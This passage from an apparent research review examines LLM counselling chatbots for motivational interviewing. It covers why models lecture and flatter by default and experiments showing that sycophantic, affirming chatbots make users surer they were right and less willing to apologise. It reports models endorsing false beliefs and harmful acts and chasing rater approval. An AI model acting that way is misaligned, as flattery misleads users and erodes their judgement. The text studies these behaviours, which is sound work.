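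Better instructions didn't bring these sessions up to the level in Jha and colleagues' study, though. Even with the structured prompt, the relational scores stayed below the MITI's "fair" threshold of 3.5. The prompt asked for reflections that added nuance or meaning, but GPT-4-turbo mostly paraphrased what the client had said. Kiuchi and colleagues suggest that the prompt should have explained which unspoken meanings to pursue, such as feelings, values, competing motives and the client's own change talk, but they didn't test this. Across the sessions, the experts still complained of directiveness, shallow reflection of emotion and too little exploration of change talk.

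The difference between live and fixed conversations probably explains much of the remaining gap. Oster and colleagues' chatbot got worse as the session went on, and GPTCoach also gave more unsolicited advice later in the conversation. A fixed transcript prevents this kind of decline. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues that also kept the client's words fixed. Three Chinese models received global ratings of about 4 in that study, even though only 24% to 31% of their reflections were complex. However, Hu and colleagues had retrained the models on MI-style dialogues, which may also have raised the ratings. In live conversations, the much newer GPT-5.2 with MIBot's instructions got a commitment from only 23% of Evoke-Sim's less obliging clients.

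Newer models may also be better at MI. Kiuchi and colleagues generated their sessions in April 2024, and Jha and colleagues chose their models more than a year later. But neither team ran the same model on both live and fixed conversations, so we can't separate the effect of better models from that of an easier test. In Kiuchi and colleagues' sessions, replacing GPT-4-turbo with Claude 3 Opus made no significant difference when the prompt stayed the same, though six sessions per counsellor could easily be too few to detect a difference.

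The studies also differed in their raters. Kiuchi and colleagues' experts had no shared training in the scales and agreed poorly with one another, so the averages of eight to ten ratings per session are much more trustworthy than any single rating. Jha and colleagues' two coders trained together and agreed well on the global ratings, but only moderately on what counts as giving information. One of them had written the human counsellor's replies for the 96 transcripts and might have recognised her own work, which would tend to favour the human.

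Developers who use a language model to check their prompts may not notice these weaknesses. In 2026, Kiuchi and colleagues had four newer models rate the same sessions. The experts rated the sessions with the minimal instruction 2.39 out of 5 overall, while the models' averages ranged from 4.03 to 4.72. The models' explanations for high scores often cited a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came close to the experts when rating how well the counsellor cultivated change talk, so asking a specific question produced a much better judgement than asking for an overall rating.

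### Choosing a strategy before writing

GPTCoach's second chain is an example of strategy-first prompting, in which the model chooses what a reply should do before writing it. CAMI, a counsellor built by Yang and colleagues (2025), goes further by first inferring how ready the client is to change, then looking for a topic that might motivate them, and then writing a reply using a suitable MI strategy.

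In an invented example, a client says, "I'd like more energy for my kids, but I'm exhausted by seven." A model that answers immediately might well offer tips on sleep and exercise. A strategy-first system would first identify the client's ambivalence and reason to change, then choose the children as the topic and an open question as the strategy. It might then ask, "What would you do with them if you had the energy?" These steps give the model a specific reason to follow up, which GPTCoach's list of strategies did not.

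Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system they built, called Aimi, in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*. Aimi uses the open model Llama 3.3 70B and treats MI as four stages: engaging the client, focusing on a change, evoking reasons for it, and planning. One prompt checks whether the client has met the goals of the current stage. A second chooses from the strategies that suit that stage and plans the reply, and a third writes the reply. If the client doubts the goal during planning and wants to try a different one, the program goes back to evoking.

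The stages are meant to stop the model from planning too soon. Shenoi and colleagues tested Aimi on 18 adults in Singapore, who pretended to be physically inactive. Each participant chatted by text with three coaches in turn: Aimi, a human novice with a 10-hour online course and two days of practice in MI, and a scripted agent that offered ready-made answers to click. An MI expert coded every session using an older version of the MISC. The table gives the median for each coach.

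| | Aimi | Human novice | Scripted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Open questions, as a share of questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Change talk, as a share of talk for or against change | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating of the coach, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Aimi drew out more change talk than the novice and asked a larger share of open questions, and both differences are too large to attribute to chance. The differences in reflection could be due to chance. The expert gave both coaches the same overall rating of average competence.

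This is the most direct evidence that a workflow can elicit change talk, but the participants weren't describing problems of their own. Two thirds already met the physical activity guidelines, so many were inventing both the habit and the reasons for changing it. People who are role-playing can be as agreeable as simulated clients. The figure for the scripted agent is even weaker evidence, because participants could only choose from replies that the developers had written. The researchers also couldn't fully randomise the order of the coaches, and only one person did the coding.

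Participants' ratings of the three coaches didn't differ significantly, but their comments on Aimi suggest that too much reflecting can irritate people, just as too much praise can. They liked how closely it followed what they said, yet many found its constant paraphrasing repetitive or robotic. In *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) built an alcohol counsellor with GPT-4, and Shenoi and colleagues note that people found its many complex reflections redundant.

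Aimi's users also complained of too many questions and too little advice. One asked for a suggestion and got one phrased as another question. Another was asked how walking might help with health problems and thought the coach should explain that. Shenoi and colleagues respond that MI takes effort and that users need to know what to expect from it. That is reasonable for people who expected a personal trainer, but it doesn't justify withholding advice from someone who requests it, since under the MITI, asking for advice counts as permission to give it. Instructions that discourage all advice can therefore make a chatbot more frustrating to use and less faithful to MI.

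### What happened to real smokers

MIBot has been tested on real smokers. Ali and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single long prompt instead of a chain of prompts. They started with a short prompt, tried it on simulated smokers and on colleagues playing smokers, and revised it at fortnightly meetings between engineers and MI clinicians.

The clinicians disliked that GPT-4o wrote too much, assumed things about how people smoked, and turned to smoking before it had built any rapport. The revised prompt instructed the model to give shorter replies in simpler language and to wait for sustain talk to decline before discussing plans. The researchers also added three prompts to monitor the conversation. They used one to detect harmful replies and have GPT-4o rewrite them, another to identify users who weren't taking part seriously, and the third to detect when either side tried to end the conversation.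 They didn't measure the effect of each revision.

They paid 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day to talk to MIBot, choosing mostly those with little confidence that they could quit. The smokers rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, just after it and a week later.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in being able to quit | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
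| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The smokers' confidence rose by 1.7 points over the week. About 60% became more confident, 28% stayed the same and 14% became less confident. The rise in importance was smaller but statistically significant, while the change in readiness could have been due to chance. For comparison, Ali and colleagues cite a study in which smokers' confidence rose by 2.5 points after five sessions of MI with a human counsellor over ten weeks.

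There was no control group, so we don't know how much of the improvement MIBot caused. People chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time, even without an intervention. Answering questions about quitting might also have made participants think about it, and paid volunteers may give the answers they think researchers want. It is encouraging that scores rose immediately and stayed higher for a week, but each of these explanations could produce the same pattern. Other research has found that confidence predicts quitting, but higher confidence doesn't mean that someone has quit.

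Confidence is also a poor measure of whether MIBot elicited smokers' own reasons for change, because a chatbot that only encouraged them might raise it too. The importance rating is more relevant, and it rose by about half a point.

The transcripts provide more direct evidence. Change talk made up 59% of what the smokers said for or against quitting, compared with 53% for clients in good MI demonstrations and 23% for clients in bad ones. This makes it unlikely that MIBot mainly provoked people into defending cigarettes. But the demonstrations covered other habits as well as smoking, and results varied so widely within each group that the six-point lead over the good demonstrations is only weak evidence that MIBot elicited more change talk.

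Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the transcripts, after comparing its labels with those of four people on ten conversations. The labels agreed well for a few broad groups of remarks, and GPT-4o labelled 98% of MIBot's remarks as consistent with MI. Those groups are too broad to show how often MIBot affirmed or praised people. In a dissertation on the labelling program, Ali (2025) reports how accurately a later version, which used GPT-4.1, labelled 19 kinds of counsellor remark. It was right 70% of the time, but scored only 0.42 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare kinds the same weight as common ones. Automatic labels are therefore least dependable for the finer distinctions needed to judge whether chatbots explain and praise instead of eliciting people's own reasons for change.

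Of the smokers, 92% enjoyed talking to MIBot and 66% found it helpful. They rated its empathy 42 out of 50, while nurses in another study scored about 46. Although MIBot followed MI closely by its developers' count, its weaker points included showing interest in the smokers as whole people and helping them make a plan.

A randomised trial could show how much of the rise in confidence MIBot caused, and Ali and colleagues plan to compare it with a simpler digital programme. Such trials are rare. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies of AI systems that use MI, includes three. All three involved smokers and measured their motivation or intention to quit, rather than whether they quit. One compared an MI chatbot with a neutral one, and the other two compared one with a confrontational chatbot. General-purpose models are seldom confrontational, so a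 comparison with a chatbot that explains and encourages would be more useful.

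## Why do models explain and praise by default, and what training changes it?

Instructions have to overcome a model's existing habits, which tend to return as a conversation goes on. A chat model acquires these habits in three stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of text (pretraining), then to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). Finally, they have it write its own replies and train it to produce more like the ones raters prefer (preference training).

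Explaining and praising have four main proposed causes. Raters may prefer replies that please them. They usually judge one reply at a time, which may favour a complete answer over a question. Developers may train models to be warm. Companies may also earn more when users enjoy the conversation and come back.

All four explanations could be true at once, but each predicts something different. If raters' tastes cause the problem, raters should pick agreeable replies even when the user is wrong, and sycophancy should grow during preference training. If the cause is rating one reply at a time, the same raters should change their ratings once they see how the conversation turned out. If the cause is warmth, a model that learns warmth without any raters should still become more sycophantic. If the cause is engagement, companies should keep versions that raise usage even when those versions do badly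 on other tests.

### Training on human preferences

Preference training usually works through a second model. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they think is better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a preference model, which scores any reply by how likely people are to choose it. They then train the chat model to write replies that score highly. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the preference model will give those replies high scores and the chat model will learn to agree.

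Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this account on 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 labelled the replies for 23 features, such as being truthful, being empathetic or matching the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

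The team then examined the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the misconception. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. So the preference model seems to have rewarded explanation as well as agreement, which may help explain why some chatbots lecture. Style could account for part of the difference, because people wrote the bare corrections and a model wrote the explained ones.

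Even in 2023, preference training didn't seem to be the only cause of sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's preference training, but the model was already sycophantic before it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with model size and with instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, so a model can become more sycophantic without being trained on raters' preferences.

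A slight preference among raters can still have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training. RLHF rewards the model for high scores but penalises it for moving far from where it started. In the ideal result, each reply's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(score ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

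Whether training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more or less often depends on which reply scores higher when the user is wrong. In a hypothetical case, a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and those replies score half a point more than corrections. Training raises the share to 41% when the penalty weight β is 1, and to 76% when β is 0.25. If corrections scored half a point more instead, the same training would reduce the share to 21% and 5%, respectively.

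To investigate why models explain and praise by default, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of human preferences between replies in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). A language model rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

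| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These averages include many cases where the user was right and deserved agreement. Mistaken claims about morals or relationships are a harder test and closer to what a counselling client might say. For those claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The effect of raters' preferences therefore seems to vary between collections, from substantial to very small.

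Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these collections, so the habits each would produce are unknown. A collection in which users are mostly right might teach a model to agree in general, including with users who are wrong. The scale measures only agreement, not unrequested advice, and it scores a clarifying question lower than a neutral reply, so a gap in favour of agreeable replies could partly reflect a dislike of being questioned.

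Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that follows a written rubric. To test the effect, the Meta team picked 20 values that seemed likely to make the model favour sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write the rubrics. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against each rubric and against a rubric for the opposite value.

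After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The gap grew steadily during training and was widest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Twenty values picked at random produced gaps in both directions. A developer who asks for a supportive counsellor could therefore get a more sycophantic one by accident, but the experiment used one small model and a hand-picked list of values, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

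### Rating one reply at a time

A model may give an ambivalent smoker a list of unrequested tips, which a preference for agreement doesn't explain. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, attribute this to the timing of the ratings. Raters compare replies within a single session, so training favours whatever seems most helpful or soothing at that moment. Benefits such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal appear later, after the ratings have been collected.

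In another invented case, a man with diabetes says, "I keep meaning to test my blood sugar, but I never get round to it." One chatbot tells him it's great that he wants to stay on top of his health and gives him five tips. Another asks, "What would you want the test to tell you?" A rater who sees only these replies might give the first 4 out of 5 and the second 3, because the first is a complete answer.

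When the first chatbot gives tips, the man says he has tried reminders. It offers more tips, he says he is too busy, and its two replies after the opening one get 2 each. When the second chatbot asks its question, he says he wants to know whether he is safe to drive his grandchildren. It reflects this and then asks when he could test, and those replies get 4 and 5. To account for what followed, each opening reply's score is added to the scores of the later replies, with the second reply counted at 90% and the third at 81% because they are further away. The tips now score 4 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 7.42, and the question scores 3 + 3.6 + 4.05 = 10.65.

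The ranking reverses only because the question worked. If the man had dismissed it, the tips would have ranked higher at every stage. People may also still prefer advice after a whole conversation, as some of Aimi's users did.

To test this directly, researchers could have the same people rate replies immediately and again after the conversation, train one model on each set of ratings, and count the questions each model asks. Satisfaction at the end would still be an imperfect measure of the outcome that matters, which is whether the man tests his blood sugar. Anderson and colleagues point out that such outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, and that it is hard to tell which of many replies led to them. These difficulties are a good reason to expect developers to rely on immediate ratings, but the paper by Anderson and colleagues is an argument with no experiment.

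### Training for warmth

Many companies want their chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of training models to sound warm, without using any raters. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations more warmly while keeping the content the same. The rewriting instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

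Before and after the training, each model answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, the user also expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
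| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a mistaken belief | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase in error rate as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average increase for plain questions. Even that smaller increase is serious, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a mistaken belief.

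Warmth itself, rather than retraining in general, seems to cause the extra errors. Training three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies had effects ranging from a 3-point rise in errors to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

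So warmth can increase sycophancy without any new ratings. This effect isn't fully separate from preference training, however, because all five models had already been through their developers' own training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model could learn both habits from ordinary text. Alternatively, they suggest, earlier raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness, and the new training strengthened what the model had learned from them. Repeating the experiment on models that had only been through pretraining would help decide between these explanations.

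Warmth is a poor explanation for lecturing. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, although the rewriting instructions asked for few additions. The study measured factual accuracy, so it is only indirectly relevant to counselling. A warm chatbot might agree more readily that five cigarettes a day are harmless, but the results don't show whether it would ask a smoker fewer questions.

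### Commercial reward for engagement

Anderson and colleagues also argue that companies have a financial reason to please users, because charging by use and setting retention targets both reward conversations that people enjoy and return to. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 54.6% of the 500 participants chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, which is evidence that flattery can keep users. It is still only an inference that companies train for flattery because they would gain from it. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in 2025, but the flattery could have been either deliberate or a mistake.

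The engagement incentive also explains praise better than it explains advice. A question invites another message, so a company that wanted longer conversations might well train its chatbot to ask more questions. But in Oster and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4o gave advice and tried to finish early. Confirming the engagement explanation would require company records of which versions staff rejected and why, or an experiment that trains two otherwise identical models, one on user retention and the other on users' later progress.

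### Changing the user's words

Another way to test these explanations is to keep the model the same and change its input. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute varied the user's wording. They wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions. Some were plain statements, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or the same in the third person ("the user believes"). Half of the assertions denied the claim.

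GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to questions and assertions, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored near zero. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and higher still when the user sounded certain or spoke in the first person. Telling the model to restate an assertion as a question and then answer the question reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The reduction was largest when a separate model restated the assertion.

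Some of this effect is built in, because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. But the results show that the same model is much more sycophantic once the user has taken a side, as we would expect if training had rewarded matching users' views. Warmth training or imitation could produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possible causes.

It does suggest that counselling is a risky setting, because clients mostly make assertions, usually about themselves and sometimes with great conviction. If a smoker says "It's just not the right time", a chatbot could avoid simply agreeing by restating this as "Is it the right time to quit?" But it would then be answering a question the smoker never asked, and might well lecture the smoker. Dubois and colleagues fixed replies at 150 to 200 words and didn't score advice, so their results don't show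 whether restating leads to lecturing.

Information about the user can also make a chatbot more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a paragraph describing the user before a message that invited undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. A counselling chatbot that stores information about its clients could therefore become more agreeable as that information accumulates.

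### Retraining models for MI

If training produced these habits, different training should be able to change them. Three studies tried this for MI. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) trained three Chinese-language models to imitate MI dialogues. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp et al., 2026) trained a small model to plan each reply for a larger one. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu et al., 2026) trained a coach and a simulated client against each other.

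| Study | Compared with | Gain | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The same models before training | Wording closer to reference replies; no comparison of MI skill | A program that counts shared words |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o with a prompt describing MI | Reflections per question up from 0.28 to 1.17; clients motivated to change up from 32% to 47% | A trained classifier for the reflections; simulated clients |
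| Long and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with the same prompt as the coach | Average rating of 4.24 instead of 3.73; faulty sentences 0.3% instead of 11.6% | GPT-5.4-mini |

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 ordinary counselling dialogues in the style of MI, then retrained models on them. Two trained students used the MITI to code 30 conversations with the retrained models and 30 human MI dialogues. The retrained models scored about 4 out of 5, and researchers played the clients live, so the scores didn't depend on fixed transcripts. But the students didn't code any conversations with the models from before training, so the scores can't show that the training improved the models' MI.

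The old habits persisted after retraining. Per word, the retrained models gave roughly five to seven times as much information as the human counsellors, persuaded two to four times as often and affirmed about twice as often. These ratios are rough, because the human dialogues were much longer and the researchers had translated them from English. The models also wrote 44 to 52 words per turn, while the counsellors in their training dialogues averaged 29. The 2,000 training examples may have been too few to undo earlier training. The clients in the test also wrote far less than those in the training dialogues, which may have left more of the conversation to the models.

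Yang and colleagues left GPT-4o, which writes the replies to the client, unchanged and trained a small planner, MIThinker, to guide it. Before each reply, the planner writes a note on what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, and on how far they trust the counsellor. It then chooses an MI strategy. Since human counsellors don't record their thoughts, the team had a language model reconstruct them from 110 demonstration sessions of good MI. The team then trained the planner to imitate these reconstructions, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward well-formed and reasonable plans.

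With only a prompt describing MI, GPT-4o asked three or four questions for every reflection. With the planner, it reflected slightly more often than it asked questions. GPT-4o itself was unchanged, so it could evidently reflect all along, and its default must partly come from choosing the wrong move. Most of the gain came from training the planner by imitation, which raised the ratio of reflections to questions to 1.11. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 1.17. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without the planner hardly helped, giving a ratio of 0.30.

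The improvement in eliciting change talk was smaller. The score for cultivating change talk, as rated by GPT-4o, rose from 2.51 to 3.14, compared with 3.95 for good human sessions. Three experts who rated some of the sessions thought the planner was about as good as CAMI, the more elaborate prompted system. CAMI motivated more of the simulated clients (53%) but took seven times as long to reply.

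Long and colleagues score each reply partly by how the conversation goes afterwards, instead of rating it alone. At selected points in a simulated session, their coach tries several replies, and the simulated client answers each of them in several ways. A judge rates every coach reply for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy. The program adds the discounted ratings of later replies to each reply's own rating, much as in the blood sugar example, and trains the coach to prefer replies with better totals. It also trains the client to say things that the coach handles badly.

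The judge's rubric counts eight kinds of sentence as faults, including reassurance, unsolicited advice and planning too soon. A coach trained only to imitate dialogues written by GPT-4o-mini had these faults in 25% of its sentences. After 12 rounds of the new training, the rate was 0.3%. Even with the whole rubric in its prompt, GPT-5.5 had a rate of about 12%, and more than a quarter when the client was resistant.

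These differences are large, but GPT-5.4-mini judged the coach both during training and in the final test, so the coach had been trained to score well with the same judge that later compared it with GPT-5.5. A trained MI practitioner ranked a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and largely agreed with them, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect the judge's quirks. With ambivalent clients, the people MI is meant for, GPT-5.5 with the rubric got a higher average rating than the trained coach, though the coach still committed fewer faults.

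The study shows that training with a judge that penalises advice and reassurance can remove them from a model's replies. It doesn't show that ratings caused these habits, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. It also doesn't show how much looking ahead contributed. A version in which the client stopped learning did much worse than the full method, but testing the effect of looking ahead would require a version that rated each reply only on its own.

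### Which explanations hold for commercial models?

Companies publish little about how they train their chat models, so most explanations of a particular product's habits are conjecture. Claude 2 is an exception, because Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, could test its preference model. For later models, researchers have to infer the effect of raters from how the models behave and from data that may differ from the companies' own.

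It is better documented that companies want their models to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cite public statements in which OpenAI says it wants its models to be empathetic and engaging, and Anthropic describes a warm relationship with users. It is unknown how much sycophancy this adds to the finished products, since a company can train for warmth and accuracy together. It is also unclear how much companies still rely on ratings of single replies, and whether engagement figures influence what they train for.

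Whatever the causes, they don't affect all commercial models equally. In the Meta study, the 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 48% when given no information about the user. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were clearly less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5.5, which is newer than both, broke the rules of MI in about one sentence in eight when instructed to follow them. These results come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a developer can reduce a model's agreement with mistaken users without teaching it to elicit a client's own reasons for change.

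## What does an affirming chatbot do to its users' judgement and conduct?

The effect of affirmation on users probably depends on what the chatbot affirms. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot, "My sister went on about my drinking in front of everyone at Dad's birthday. She wanted to humiliate me, so I'm not going to hers for Christmas."

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister's comments about his drinking hurt him and that he is now staying away from her. The reply "That must have hurt" affirms his feeling, "She was clearly out to embarrass you" affirms his interpretation of events, and "Staying away sounds like a healthy boundary" affirms a course of action. He would probably find all three replies supportive. Affirming the feeling carries little risk because he knows whether he was hurt, but the chatbot has only his account of what his sister did and why. Agreeing about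 her motives also gives him a reason to ignore what she said about his drinking.

Anderson and colleagues similarly distinguish empathic support from endorsing what a user believes or intends. They imagine a user who keeps asking about a love interest's ambiguous signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of such answers can delay the user's honest assessment of the situation.

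### Praise for not being ready

A chatbot can also strengthen a client's case against change while praising something else. Suppose the man says, "I'm not ready to stop drinking", and the chatbot answers, "I really admire how honest you're being about not being ready." The compliment is for his honesty, but the statement that earned it is sustain talk. The easiest way for him to accept the compliment is to repeat that he isn't ready, perhaps by saying, "Thanks. Yeah, I'm just not there yet."

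Under the rules Zhu and colleagues used to label clients' remarks, a client's agreement with a counsellor's statement against change counts as further sustain talk. The scale Yang and colleagues used to rate how well counsellors soften sustain talk gives its lowest score to those whose replies consistently bring out more or deeper arguments for staying the same. A counsellor wouldn't get that score for one compliment that brought out such arguments, but might if such compliments were habitual.

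This is an inference from the scoring rules, not an experimental result. The students in Apodaca and colleagues' study seldom followed an affirmation with sustain talk, although their therapists may have affirmed them mostly after hopeful remarks. A counsellor could also credit the man's honesty while leaving the subject open: "You don't make promises you can't keep. What would have to be different for you to feel ready?"

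### How often models take the user's side

The best-known experiments on affirmation concern courses of action. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three collections of messages:

- In 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher.
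- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had judged every writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- In 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The technology news site The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said that leaving it on the tree wasn't wrong, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park for having no bins.

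The percentages for the advice requests and the harmful acts are based only on replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. For harmful acts, a typical model gave such a reply to about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the 6,560. Cheng and colleagues report that counting the other replies in various ways doesn't remove the gap between models and people.

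According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to give only a verdict of guilty or not guilty on the Reddit posts. A model guessing at random would side with the writer half the time, so the 51% figure could reflect poor moral judgement as much as sycophancy. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which their developers have since replaced.

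### Quarrels imagined and remembered

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

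In a third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified or one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirming replies than after disapproving ones. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

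| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
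| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who got affirming replies were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither the tone of a reply nor its supposed source affected these judgements, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, and many described the affirming chatbot as fair or honest.

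Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

The main weakness is the comparison. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so the results can't show how much of each difference came from affirmation and how much from being told that one's behaviour was unjustified. They say they left it out because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. But a counsellor who tells clients their behaviour is unjustified is confronting them, which MI forbids, so the experiments compare two kinds of reply that a good MI counsellor would avoid.

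It is also unclear whether the chatbot misled the people in the live chats. Forum users had judged the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, which the researchers chose to be ambiguous, so some of those who felt less need to apologise may not have owed an apology.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team included Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral chatbot. They compared GPT-4o instructed to agree with users against a version that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and they used a second call to the model to remove any validating language from the neutral version. This comparison was part of the same project in which most participants chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot.

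The project is best known for finding that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful. In that study, 592 people each had one conversation about a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, then imagined discussing the problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, by 0.18 of a standard deviation. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, by 0.26 of a standard deviation. Both effects are small, and the study did not test whether the imagined conversation would actually have taken more effort.

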